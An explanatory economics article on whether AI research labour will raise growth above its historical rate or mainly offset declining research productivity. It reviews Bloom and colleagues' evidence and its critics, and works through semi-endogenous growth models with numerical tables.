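# Whether AI will accelerate economic growth or only offset declining research productivity

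## What it would mean for AI to accelerate growth or only to sustain it

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. Economists usually measure it as growth in gross domestic product (GDP) per person. In the United States, GDP per person has grown at a steady average of about 2% a year for 150 years, though faster in some decades than in others. The number of researchers multiplied over much of that time, and *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) concludes that each researcher now adds less to growth.

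Artificial intelligence (AI) that can do research work adds to the supply of researchers. This might lift growth well above 2%, or it might only offset the decline in each researcher's productivity. In the second case, growth would stay near its old rate, but AI would still have mattered a great deal because growth would have slowed without it.

### Productivity and ideas

An economy can produce more by adding workers and machines, or by getting more out of the ones it has. The second raises total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Statisticians don't observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital can't account for.

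The economist Robert Solow developed the method in the 1950s. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on the history of growth theory, reports that the average American worker produced more than twice as much in 1949 as in 1909, with only about 30% more capital. By Solow's calculation, technical change explained seven-eighths of that gain. His theory also explains why adding machines cannot by itself keep incomes rising. Each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, and eventually the upkeep of all the machines uses up everything a new one adds.

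TFP is a remainder, so it picks up more than technology. Jones (2022) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that TFP in Italy and Spain fell for two decades. Clearly neither country lost its stock of ideas, and Jones attributes the fall to the increasing misallocation of labour and capital. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy adds that part of the American slowdown since 2000 reflects factors such as consumers spending more on services.

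Over the long run, though, growth theory attributes rising income per person to new ideas, for a reason Paul Romer set out in 1990. Equipping a million workers with computers takes a million computers, but once a spreadsheet program has been written, all of them can use it at the same time. Economists call such goods nonrival; Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, prefers "infinitely usable". Building a second factory identical to the first, with the same number of workers, doubles output without a new blueprint. If the blueprint is improved as well, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per worker, but on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it.

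Since people have to find the ideas, Bloom and colleagues split growth into two parts:

productivity growth = research productivity × research effort

Research effort here means the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. In Clancy's example, an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, has 1,000 effective researchers. If it spends $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, it still has 1,000, even if half the money goes on equipment. AI labour can be counted in the same unit. Research productivity is productivity growth divided by research effort, so the equation holds by definition and explains nothing by itself. If effort rises twentyfold and growth stays the same, research productivity has fallen to a twentieth of its earlier level, whatever the cause.

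### The idea production function

To say why research productivity changes, economists need an equation for how quickly new ideas arrive. They call it the idea production function, and Jones's 2022 review writes it in this form:

growth rate of A = (research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, usually approximated by TFP. In words, the percentage growth rate of ideas depends on how much effort goes into finding them and how many have already been found.

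The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery. If λ is 0.5, the pace rises by only 41%, because some of the added researchers repeat what others are doing. The exponent β (beta), the diminishing-returns parameter, sets how steeply ideas get harder to find. When λ is 1, research effort must rise by β% to keep growth constant after productivity rises by 1%.

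If β is zero, the stock of ideas drops out of the equation. A fixed number of researchers then produces the same percentage growth for ever, and permanently increasing their number raises growth permanently. Romer assumed this in his original model, partly because it kept the mathematics simple.

With a positive β, a fixed team of researchers produces smaller and smaller percentage gains, though the absolute gains need not shrink. Clancy gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields climbed from about 100 bushels per acre towards 150, the annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Constant effort with constant absolute gains corresponds to a β of exactly 1. Some critics look at a record like this and deny that ideas have become harder to find. The disagreement is partly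 about what "harder to find" means, but whether incomes can keep growing at 2% a year depends on the percentage gains.

If β were negative, each discovery would speed up the next so much that even a research team of fixed size would produce a rising growth rate. Aghion, Jones and Jones solve an equation of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and show that A becomes infinite in a finite time. Physical limits would presumably prevent this, so β could be negative only for a limited period.

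Many papers write the same equation in terms of the absolute increase in ideas and use the symbol φ (phi), which equals 1 − β. Romer's case of β = 0 becomes φ = 1, and the β of about 3 that Jones takes from the American data becomes a φ of about −2. The change in notation can mislead, because a φ of 0.5 means that past discoveries help today's researchers, but percentage growth still fades unless research effort keeps rising, because β is also 0.5.

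How fast must effort rise? For growth to hold steady, the two terms on the right of the equation have to cancel out. The effort term grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, while the drag from past discoveries grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives:

long-run growth of A = λ × (growth rate of research effort) ÷ β

With λ at 1 and β at 3, research effort that grows by 3% a year sustains productivity growth of 1% a year. If the research workforce stopped growing, productivity growth would dwindle towards zero, however large the workforce was. Economists call models with this property semi-endogenous. In these models, growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. Population growth sets the limit because the share of people who do research cannot rise for ever. AI could loosen that link because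 the number of AI researchers need not depend on population growth.

### Level effects and growth effects

In the long-run formula, economic growth depends on how fast research effort grows, not on how large it is. A single jump in effort therefore makes the economy richer, but growth eventually returns to its old rate. This is a level effect, whereas a growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

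If productivity is growing at 1% a year and AI doubles research effort overnight, productivity growth jumps to 2% when λ is 1. Research effort then goes on growing at its old pace, but the faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so productivity growth drifts back to 1%. With a β of 3, the economy ends up about 26% more productive than it would otherwise have been. Jones calculates that half of the extra growth is gone after 14 years if β is 3, after 41 years if β is 1, and after 203 years if β is 0.2, the value he gives for computer chips. A level effect can therefore look like a permanent acceleration to people living through it.

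*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity as workplaces adopted it, but the extra growth stopped once they all had it. The electric dynamo kept growth higher for longer because it led to further inventions, including new factory layouts. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient, and the paper credits inventions of that type with a sustained increase in growth. In the semi-endogenous equation, however, an instrument that doubles every researcher's effectiveness once has the same effect as the overnight doubling above. Growth stays higher permanently only if better instruments keep arriving or AI systems keep improving.

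Level effects can still be large. Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of America's 2% growth since 1950 to population growth. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, a rising share of resources going into research and a better use of talent, none of which can continue indefinitely. These one-time gains have sustained growth for more than half a century, and AI might provide another.

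### Elasticity of substitution

How much AI can add to research also depends on how well it can substitute for the people it works with. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a journey takes an hour by train and an hour on foot, doubling the train's speed cuts the total from two hours to an hour and a half. Even an infinitely fast train would cut it only to one hour, because the walk is a weak link, or bottleneck.

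Tasks behave like this when σ is below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that in this case, even infinite output of every task except one leaves total output finite, because the remaining task limits the whole. When σ is above 1, more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, so a single task no longer limits total output. Aghion and colleagues treat a σ below 1 as the natural case for research. They note that with a higher value, their model produces explosive growth from capital accumulation alone, without any automation, which is hard to reconcile with 150 years of steady growth.

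### Offset, restoration, acceleration and explosive growth

Any claim that AI will speed up growth needs a baseline, and there are at least two candidates. One is the 2% a year by which American income per person has grown since the late nineteenth century. The other is the growth of US output per hour of work from 1947 to 2007. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts that at 2.3% a year, and the rate since at 1.6%. The two measures can diverge because income per person also depends on how many people work and for how long. A return to 2.3% would feel like a boom to anyone who began work after 2007, but it would only restore the earlier rate.

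Offset means that AI keeps growth near its recent rate when it would otherwise have fallen. This would be hard to detect, because growth statistics would look normal and the slower economy without AI could only be modeled. Earlier inventions may have had the same effect. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that the American economy may have needed all the great inventions since 1870 just to keep growing at 2%.

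Restoration would return growth to an earlier, faster rate, for instance by raising growth in output per hour from 1.6% to 2.3%. Acceleration is growth faster than the richest economies have ever sustained. Income per person rising by 4% or 5% a year for decades would clearly qualify.

Explosive growth has two definitions that do not always agree. Aghion and colleagues define it as a growth rate that keeps rising, either without limit but finite at every moment (their Type I) or so fast that output becomes infinite by some date (Type II). Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses a threshold of 30% annual growth in the world economy, ten times its average since 1900. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also uses a threshold, an order of magnitude above the growth rate typical of today's leading economies. Steady growth of 30% a year would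 meet Davidson's definition but not that of Aghion and colleagues, while growth that rose from 2% to 3% over several decades and kept rising could count as the early part of a Type I explosion.

The annual growth rates in these outcomes look close, but the gaps become very wide as growth compounds. For the lower rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives roughly the doubling time in years.

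| Growth per year | Years to double | Income after 15 years, starting from 100 | What the rate represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 44 | 127 | US output per hour since 2007 |
| 2.0% | 35 | 135 | US income per person over 150 years |
| 2.3% | 30 | 141 | US output per hour, 1947–2007 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 199 | An acceleration |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 1,001 | A tenfold rise in 15 years |
| 30% | 2.6 | 5,119 | Davidson's threshold, for world output |

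After 15 years, restoration would leave people about a tenth better off than the recent trend would. Over the same period, income would grow by about a third at 2% a year and double at 4.7%. At 16.6% it would grow tenfold, so a child born poor by today's standards could be rich by the same standards at age 15.

### Four positions

Forecasts of how AI will affect growth take four broad positions, and Jones alone has written in support of the possibility of three of them. The first is that AI is the latest in a line of great inventions and will mainly offset the decline in research productivity, keeping growth near 2% for some decades. The second is that growth depends on how well firms use existing ideas and how readily market share moves to the more productive firms, and was never limited by a shortage of ideas, so cheaper research would change little. The third is that growth will take off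 once AI can do all the tasks of research, because income from new ideas would fund more machines, which would produce more ideas. The fourth, held by Jones and Tonetti, is that automation will make growth accelerate, but slowly, because the tasks still left to people hold back all the others.

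## The evidence that each researcher now adds less to growth

Much of the evidence that research productivity has fallen comes from a single paper by Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen, Michael Webb and Charles Jones, one of the originators of semi-endogenous growth theory. They first circulated it in 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They tracked research effort and progress in computer chips, crops, medicine, large samples of firms and the American economy as a whole, and found that research productivity had fallen steeply in nearly all of them.

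### Why they looked inside products and firms

American research effort has grown for decades while productivity growth has not. This doesn't prove that researchers have become less productive. In the late 1990s Howitt, Peretto and other growth theorists suggested that a growing economy makes more kinds of products and spreads its researchers across them, so total research effort can grow without more effort going into each product.

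Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten to each, and every product improves by 2% a year. A generation later, 10,000 researchers work on 1,000 products, still ten to each, and every product still improves by 2% a year. Research effort has risen tenfold and growth hasn't changed, so research productivity for the whole economy appears to have fallen by 90%, even though each team of ten improves its product as fast as before.

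If this were the explanation, research productivity within any one product would hold steady. Bloom and colleagues tested that by choosing products for which they could measure both the progress and the research behind it. They measured research by dividing research spending by skilled wages, which rise faster than prices in a growing economy. Adjusting only for inflation would count some of the money a laboratory needs to keep the same staff as extra research. Their method therefore gives a smaller fall in research productivity than inflation-adjusted spending would.

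As the blog Nintil points out, they also optimistically assume that chips and crops have kept improving as usual, and then calculate how much more research each year's improvement takes.

### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding, which economists use for calculations like this. The pace held for about half a century.

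To measure research effort in chipmaking, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of the main chip makers and their equipment suppliers, including Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments. They also counted early firms that have since disappeared, such as Fairchild, to avoid understating effort in the 1970s. They then divided the total by the wage of college-educated men. By this measure, research effort in 2014 was 18 times its 1971 level.

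If research effort in 1971 counts as 1, research productivity in the two years is:

1971: 35 ÷ 1 = 35

2014: 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9

Each unit of research effort in 2014 therefore produced an eighteenth of the percentage progress it had produced in 1971. Research productivity fell by an average of about 6.8% a year over those 43 years, halving roughly every ten years.

The same figures give the diminishing-returns parameter, β. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled between 21 and 22 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. Dividing the doublings in research effort by the doublings in transistors gives a β of about 0.2.

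The factor of 18 depends heavily on which spending counts as chip research. It drops to 8 under a narrow definition and rises to 26 under one of the broad definitions. For Intel alone, which was a very small company in 1971, the factor is 347. When Bloom and colleagues used TFP in the semiconductor industry instead of Moore's law, research productivity fell by a factor of between 5 and 13. Research productivity falls under every definition, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

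### Crops, medicine and firms

Progress in crops is measured here by yield per acre, because seed research directly affects what an acre can produce, while yield per farmer also depends on tractors and other machinery. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on better seeds rose by a factor of about 6 for wheat, 11 for cotton and 23 for corn and soybeans. Yields kept rising at a fairly steady pace but did not speed up as research effort grew.

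Bloom and colleagues needed a different measure for medicine, since life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade rather than a steady percentage. They estimated the years of life saved as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell. They had no figures for research spending by disease, so they measured research effort by counting scientific publications and clinical trials.

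For firms, they used growth in sales, employment and similar measures. The table shows these results alongside those for chips and the whole economy.

| Field | Measure of progress | Growth in research effort per year | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 6.8% | −6.8% |
| Corn, seed research | Yield per acre | 7.8% | −9.9% |
| Soybeans, seed research | Yield per acre | 7.9% | −7.3% |
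| Wheat, seed research | Yield per acre | 4.5% | −6.1% |
| Cotton, seed research | Yield per acre | 5.9% | −3.4% |
| Cotton, including crop protection | Yield per acre | 1.3% | +1.3% |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | Years of life saved | 7.1% | −7.2% |
| Cancer, clinical trials | Years of life saved | 8.5% | −5.1% |
| Cancer, all publications | Years of life saved | 4.0% | −0.6% |
| US listed firms, over three decades | Sales | 6.7% | −11.1% |
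| US economy | TFP | 4.3% | −5.1% |

Cotton is an exception to the decline in research productivity if research on pesticides and other crop protection is counted. For cancer research, the decline is much smaller when effort is measured by publications rather than clinical trials. Cancer research also became more productive until the mid-1980s before declining. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this literature, Clancy notes that wheat and cotton yields also grew steadily for long periods with roughly constant research effort.

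The results for firms look the most dramatic but are the weakest evidence. A firm's sales can grow because it enters a new market, without any help from its research, and Clancy writes that these figures would not convince anyone on their own. They do help answer the suspicion that Bloom and colleagues picked unusual products. A separate analysis of US census data on manufacturers also helps because it counts scientists directly instead of dividing spending by wages. Research productivity in that sample fell by 6.0% a year.

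### The whole economy

Bloom and colleagues' aggregate comparison starts in 1930. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper that builds on their estimates, reports that research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year up to 2015. At that rate, it doubles every 16 years and grows more than twentyfold in 75 years.

Because TFP growth slowed, research productivity fell faster than research effort rose, declining 5.1% a year. Bloom and colleagues conclude that research effort must double about every 13 years to keep economic growth constant. Actual effort grew a little more slowly than that, so by their estimate TFP growth should have slowed, as it did.

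"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates β at 3.1 for the whole economy. In the paper's model, this means that each time TFP doubles, the economy needs about 8.6 times as many effective researchers (2^3.1) to keep growing at the same percentage rate. For chips, β is 0.2, so each doubling of transistor numbers raises the required research effort by only about 15%.

How can chips have the mildest diminishing returns when research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole? The annual fall depends on how steeply ideas get harder to find and also on how fast a field moves through them:

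annual fall in research productivity = β × annual rate of progress

Research productivity fell by about 7% a year in chips (0.2 × 35%) and about 5% a year in the whole economy (3.1 × 1.6%). Chip researchers used up their opportunities quickly because they made progress more than twenty times as fast as the economy as a whole. If transistor numbers had grown only as fast as TFP, research productivity in chips would have fallen by about 0.3% a year.

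Bloom and colleagues suggest that increased research effort may itself cause research productivity to decline. Because almost every industry could use better chips, companies greatly expanded chip research, and the field moved quickly on to harder problems. Research productivity can therefore fall steeply each year even in a successful field.

The comparison between 0.2 and 3.1 needs care, though, because β depends on the unit of progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip is worth less to the economy than doubling TFP. If it took four doublings of transistor numbers to double a chip's usefulness, β measured in usefulness would be 0.8 instead of 0.2. Chips would still have milder diminishing returns than the economy, but by a smaller margin.

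### How firmly the data establish β

The estimate that β is 3.1 assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If some do, part of the measured decline comes from crowding and not from ideas getting harder to find. With λ at three-quarters, β drops to 2.4, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The forecast of long-run growth barely changes, because it depends on λ divided by β, which falls only from 0.32 to 0.31. A lower λ would matter more if the number of AI researchers suddenly increased by a large amount, since more of the added effort would be wasted at first.

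*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of statistical methods, makes a deeper criticism. Bloom and colleagues assume an equation in which research effort drives TFP growth, then calculate the β that fits. In their data, research effort rose steadily but growth didn't. A high β would produce this pattern, but so would a λ close to zero, which would mean that measured research had little to do with TFP growth. The survey concludes that the estimate is reliable if the equation is accepted, but that a reader who rejects it could reasonably dismiss even the claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

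This is a fair criticism of the aggregate figure, because TFP also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to research. The survey extends the criticism to individual fields, where it seems less damaging, because nobody thinks transistors or corn would have kept improving without research. The field studies therefore give better grounds for believing in diminishing returns, while the exact value of 3.1 for the whole economy is much less certain. Later writers nevertheless use that value most. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, for example, uses it to work out when growth would become explosive.

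### What later studies agree on

Research productivity has also fallen outside the United States. Clancy describes a study by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the firm-level method to Germany and China. Research productivity fell about as fast among German firms as among American ones, and much faster among Chinese firms.

Miyagawa and Ishikawa compared total factor productivity growth with research effort in Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 1996 and 2015. Research productivity in manufacturing fell in all five countries. Results for information services were mixed, with research productivity in Germany higher in the second decade than in the first. In Japan, research productivity rose in some manufacturing industries and fell in others, and the overall fall was not statistically significant.

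Machine learning shows the same tendency. In a master's thesis that Clancy also reviews, Besiroglu counted the researchers who published on computer vision, language processing and machine learning on graphs, and compared their numbers with progress on standard tests, using 56 measures for computer vision alone. The number of researchers in the field rose about tenfold, but progress did not speed up. The thesis dates from 2020, before AI systems did much of the research themselves.

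Another group of studies examines science directly instead of the technologies that come from it. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, argues that discoveries are getting smaller on average, which is a weaker claim than saying that science is running out of ideas. Clancy's review for the OECD gives several indications:

- Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel prizes in the sciences went to work published in the previous 20 years. The share is now about half.
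- Scientific papers and patents increasingly cite older research, which might mean that recent work is less useful.
- As fields have grown, the list of their most cited papers has changed more slowly.
- The number of distinct phrases in a fixed sample of paper titles, a rough count of the topics under study, grew for most of the twentieth century but has fallen since about 2005.

None of these measures is very good. Nobel committees may have become slower to recognise discoveries, and citation habits change. The number of papers per author, the most obvious measure of output, held steady through the twentieth century and has since risen slightly. Some economists also read the patent record as evidence against a decline. The evidence for a decline consists of many imperfect measures, most of which move in the same direction.

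Clancy finds a consensus that a constant percentage improvement in technology usually takes more and more research effort. Exceptions are uncommon, and in several the favourable trend ended at least a decade ago. Researchers still disagree about whether the studies measure the right kind of progress, whether the rising effort means ideas are getting "harder to find", and what causes it.

### Whether the studies measure the right kind of progress

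The studies will understate research productivity if research has shifted towards goals they don't measure. Chip designers, for example, have goals besides adding transistors. Kressel, another contributor to the OECD volume, points to gains in energy efficiency and argues that overall progress in chips remains strong. Crop scientists have also worked on resistance to pests and drought, which raises farmers' profits or protects harvests in bad years but does little for yields in good years.

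Clancy accepts this but doubts that it could be large enough. For research productivity in corn to have held steady, the share of research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. In chips, the share aimed at transistor density would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015.

Bloom and colleagues similarly argue that only a measurement error that kept growing very fast could account for the decline in research productivity. Research effort in their studies typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so if research productivity were constant, the true rate of progress would have to double just as fast. If official figures missed one percentage point of growth every year, they would understate progress, but the trend in research productivity would hardly change.

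Guzey and Rischel raise a different objection. They argue that technological progress consists mainly of new kinds of technology. For example, breeding faster horses becomes harder over time, but then someone invents the car. A study that follows one product for decades will find diminishing returns even if researchers keep moving successfully to new products.

This objection applies less to the medical results, because they measure years of life saved by whatever treatment doctors used. Cancer patients benefited from surgery, then chemotherapy, then gene-based treatments, yet the years saved per clinical trial still fell. Company sales and TFP also include, in principle, the gains from new products. But these broader measures are much less precise than transistor counts, so the objection applies most to the best-measured cases.

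### Percentage gains or absolute gains

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an early version of the paper, questioned why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Clancy explains the objection with a cook who invents one new recipe a year. The cook's collection grows by a smaller percentage each year, even though the cook hasn't become any worse at inventing recipes.

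In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found serious statistical evidence that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly constant amounts across many countries and periods. American TFP has followed a straight line for about 90 years, according to a summary by NYU Stern, where Philippon teaches. Philippon argues that economists who took its falling percentage growth as a sign of weaker innovation were using the wrong model.

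Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared the additive and exponential models using Bayesian estimation, which starts with an initial probability for each model and updates it with the data. Even when they gave the additive model a low initial probability, the American data favoured it. The additive model also fitted international TFP series and professional forecasters' predictions better.

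Over several centuries, though, Philippon himself finds that the annual increments changed in size in the late 1600s, in the early 1800s and around 1930. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential curve over a long period. A critique of the 2022 paper, summarised in a comment in an online *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, found that exponential growth fits the longer record better in a fair comparison, and that the straight line's advantage in recent data comes from how the models treat random errors.

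Even if Philippon is right, research productivity still fell for the economy as a whole. The cook in the example works alone throughout, but American research effort multiplied more than twentyfold, as if the kitchen had hired twenty cooks and still produced one recipe a year. If TFP rose by the same absolute amount each year during that time, each effective researcher's absolute contribution fell by about 95%.

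Measuring absolute rather than percentage gains changes the result for some fields. In the idea production function with λ = 1, the absolute gain per researcher falls as a field advances if β is above 1 and rises if β is below 1. For corn yields between 1980 and 2008, when research effort and gains in bushels were both steady, β is 1. For chips, it is far below 1. A chip researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971, but only an eighteenth as much in percentage terms. The medical studies already measure absolute gains, in years of life, and most still show a decline.

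Clancy has two replies to the objection. The first is that growth models already account for it. They assume that a fixed quantity of real research resources, meaning researchers and their equipment, produces a fixed number of new ideas. But equipment improves as the economy grows, so the same number of researchers can do more each year. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, this improvement is just enough to turn constant absolute gains into constant percentage growth, but the studies show that in practice it has not been enough.

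He also replies that people have grown used to incomes that rise by a few percent a year and computers that double in speed every few years, and that keeping this up takes more and more effort, whatever one calls it. Philippon's own model implies that the percentage growth rate will fall towards zero, although living standards would keep rising. In that model, AI could prevent this fall only by making the annual increments larger, as happened around 1930, and then continuing to increase them.

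### Why research productivity falls

The most familiar explanation is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. On this view, the remaining discoveries are inherently harder, whoever attempts them.

Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, proposed another cause, which he called the burden of knowledge. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) summarises his argument that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to study for longer before it can add anything new. Researchers can limit how much they have to learn by specialising, but then they need to work in teams to cover a whole problem, and scientific teams have grown.

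Longer training by itself can explain only a small part of the decline. A scientist who retires at 65 and starts independent work at 31 instead of 25 has a 15% shorter career, but research productivity in chips fell by about 94%. If the burden of knowledge explains most of the decline, it would have to act mainly through specialisation and the difficulty of combining what different experts know.

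A third possibility is that institutions have become worse at supporting research. Clancy's OECD review mentions studies that attribute the decline to companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the growing use of citations to judge scientists. He does not settle how much each contributes. Institutional decline would have to be very widespread to explain the similar results in chips, crops and medicine, and in several countries, but it could have made a natural decline in research productivity steeper.

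These causes have different implications for AI. Each new human researcher has to learn a field from the beginning, but developers can train an AI system once and run many copies of it. If much of the decline comes from the burden of knowledge, AI researchers could therefore face a lower β than people have. If the easy discoveries have already been made, AI researchers will face the same β, and their number will need to increase just as fast to sustain growth. The historical estimate of 3.1 combines all these causes and comes almost entirely from a period when people did the research.

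## The case that AI will mainly offset the decline

American incomes kept growing at about 2% a year while research productivity fell, because research effort rose steeply. The case for an offset starts from doubt that people can keep increasing that effort. If the number of human researchers grows more slowly or begins to shrink, economic growth should slow too. AI would then make up for the missing research effort, and much of its contribution would be to prevent a slowdown.

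### Where 2% growth came from

Charles Jones estimated the sources of the 2% annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s. More schooling accounts for 0.5 percentage points, a larger share of people in work for 0.2, and total factor productivity (TFP) for the remaining 1.3. (Jones expresses TFP as the equivalent gain in the productivity of labour alone, which gives a higher figure than the usual measure.) He divides the 1.3 points among rising research intensity (the share of people who do research), a better allocation of talent, and population growth.

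| Source of growth | Points per year | What changed | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Workers gained almost a year of schooling per decade | People cannot spend their whole lives in school |
| More people in work | 0.2 | Employment rose from about 55% to 62% of the population | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Research intensity | 0.7 | A growing share of people did research | The share cannot pass 100% |
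| Better allocation | 0.3 | Barriers facing women and Black Americans fell | The gains end once people are in the jobs that suit them best |
| Population growth | 0.3 | The labour force grew by about 1% a year | It lasts only while the population grows |

An extra year of education raises a worker's output by roughly 5% to 7%, so an increase in average schooling of almost a year per decade adds about 0.5% a year to output per worker.

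The split within TFP is rougher. Jones tentatively attributes 0.3 points to better allocation, which leaves 1.0 for new ideas. He then assumes that a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of 1%, as it would with a β of 3 and a λ of 1. Labour force growth of 1% a year therefore accounts for 0.33 points, and research intensity must have risen by 2% a year to account for the other 0.67.

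Jones inferred that 2% from the assumptions rather than measuring it, and he calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year instead of 3%. With their figure, population growth would explain even less, about 0.2 percentage points. On either estimate, most American growth came from changes that must eventually stop.

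Some of these increases may be close to stopping. Americans born in the 1970s spent almost 14 years in education, twice as long as those born in the 1880s, but more recent generations have not stayed longer. Investment in research, software and entertainment rose from about 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6%, according to Jones's 2023 paper. American research employment grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003, but by only 2.1% a year over the next 15 years.

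If every source of growth except population growth ran out, income per person would grow by about 0.3% a year and take more than 230 years to double, compared with 35 years at the old rate. But the slowdown would be gradual. If research intensity stopped rising today and the labour force kept growing by 1% a year, the idea production function implies that new ideas would still add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth two decades from now.

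### How a falling population could end growth

Even growth of 0.3% a year depends on a growing population. Women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, and a population needs slightly more than two to hold steady without immigration. *The End of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) shows that in standard models a shrinking population eventually stops living standards from rising.

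The reason is that if the research workforce shrinks by a constant percentage each year, the total amount of research that people will ever do is finite. The stock of ideas then approaches a ceiling. Jones derives its height:

highest possible A ÷ A today = (1 + β × g ÷ (λ × η))^(1/β)

Here g is today's growth rate of ideas, and η (eta) is the rate at which the research workforce shrinks. If both are 1% a year, with β at 3 and λ at 1, the bracket comes to 4. Its cube root is 1.59, so productivity could never rise more than 59% above today's level. If the workforce shrank by 0.5% a year instead, the ceiling would be 91% above today's level.

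This result doesn't depend on ideas getting harder to find. If β were zero, productivity would still level off, at about 2.7 times its present level when both rates are 1%. Productivity would have no ceiling if the research workforce stayed the same size.

A falling population need not reduce the number of researchers soon, because only one or two people in every thousand worldwide do research. China and India could train many more, and women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. Jones calculates that having three to seven times as many researchers would eventually raise incomes by 44% to 91%. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. More researchers could therefore offset part of the decline without AI, but they would replace less than a quarter of the 1.7 points that Jones attributes to temporary sources.

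### A tenfold rise in research effort

AI could add research effort much faster. Suppose research effort grows by 3% a year and productivity by 1%, with β at 3 and λ at 1. These figures match Jones's accounting, in which the labour force grew by 1% a year and research intensity by 2%. Now suppose AI raises research effort tenfold overnight, after which effort again grows by 3% a year.

With λ at 1, productivity growth jumps from 1% to 10% a year. But with β at 3, research effort would have to rise by 30% a year to hold growth at 10%, and it rises by only 3%. Growth therefore falls quickly, to about 8% after one year. As growth falls, ideas get harder to find at a slower rate, so the decline eases. Growth settles at 1%, where the 3% rise in effort is again enough to sustain it.

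Solving the equation gives the growth rate after t years:

growth = 1% ÷ (1 − 0.9 × e^(−0.03t))

After ten years, e^(−0.3) is 0.74, so the bracket is about 0.33 and growth is 3%. Growth falls to 2% after 20 years and about 1.3% after 50. Half of the extra growth disappears in just over three years.

Productivity stays higher than it would have been without AI even after growth returns to 1%. Research effort is still ten times its no-AI level, and in the idea production function, ten times the effort can produce the same 1% growth only if A^3 is also ten times as large. Productivity is therefore about 2.15 times its no-AI level (the cube root of 10). Most of this gain takes decades to arrive, with productivity at about 1.5 times its no-AI level after ten years and 2 times after 50.

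### A single jump or continuing growth

The outcome depends heavily on what happens to research effort after the jump. The table gives annual productivity growth for five paths, all with the same β and λ.

| Path of research effort | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
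| Stops growing | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Jumps tenfold, then grows 3% a year | 10.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1% |
| Jumps tenfold, then stops growing | 10.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Grows 30% a year | 1.0% | 3.3% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10% |

If human research effort stops growing, AI must raise total research effort by 3% a year just to keep productivity growth at 1%. If people do 90% of research and AI does 10%, the amount of research done by AI has to grow by 30% in the first year. The required rate falls towards 3% as AI takes over most research. Research done by AI could therefore expand rapidly for years without raising economic growth.

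A single jump in research effort can hold off the slowdown only for a limited time. If effort jumps tenfold and then stops growing, productivity growth falls back to 1% after 30 years and keeps falling. A hundredfold jump would delay the return to 1% by only three more years, because the additional researchers would use up the easier ideas sooner. People would be much richer in the meantime, but no single jump could keep growth above 1% for more than about 33 years.

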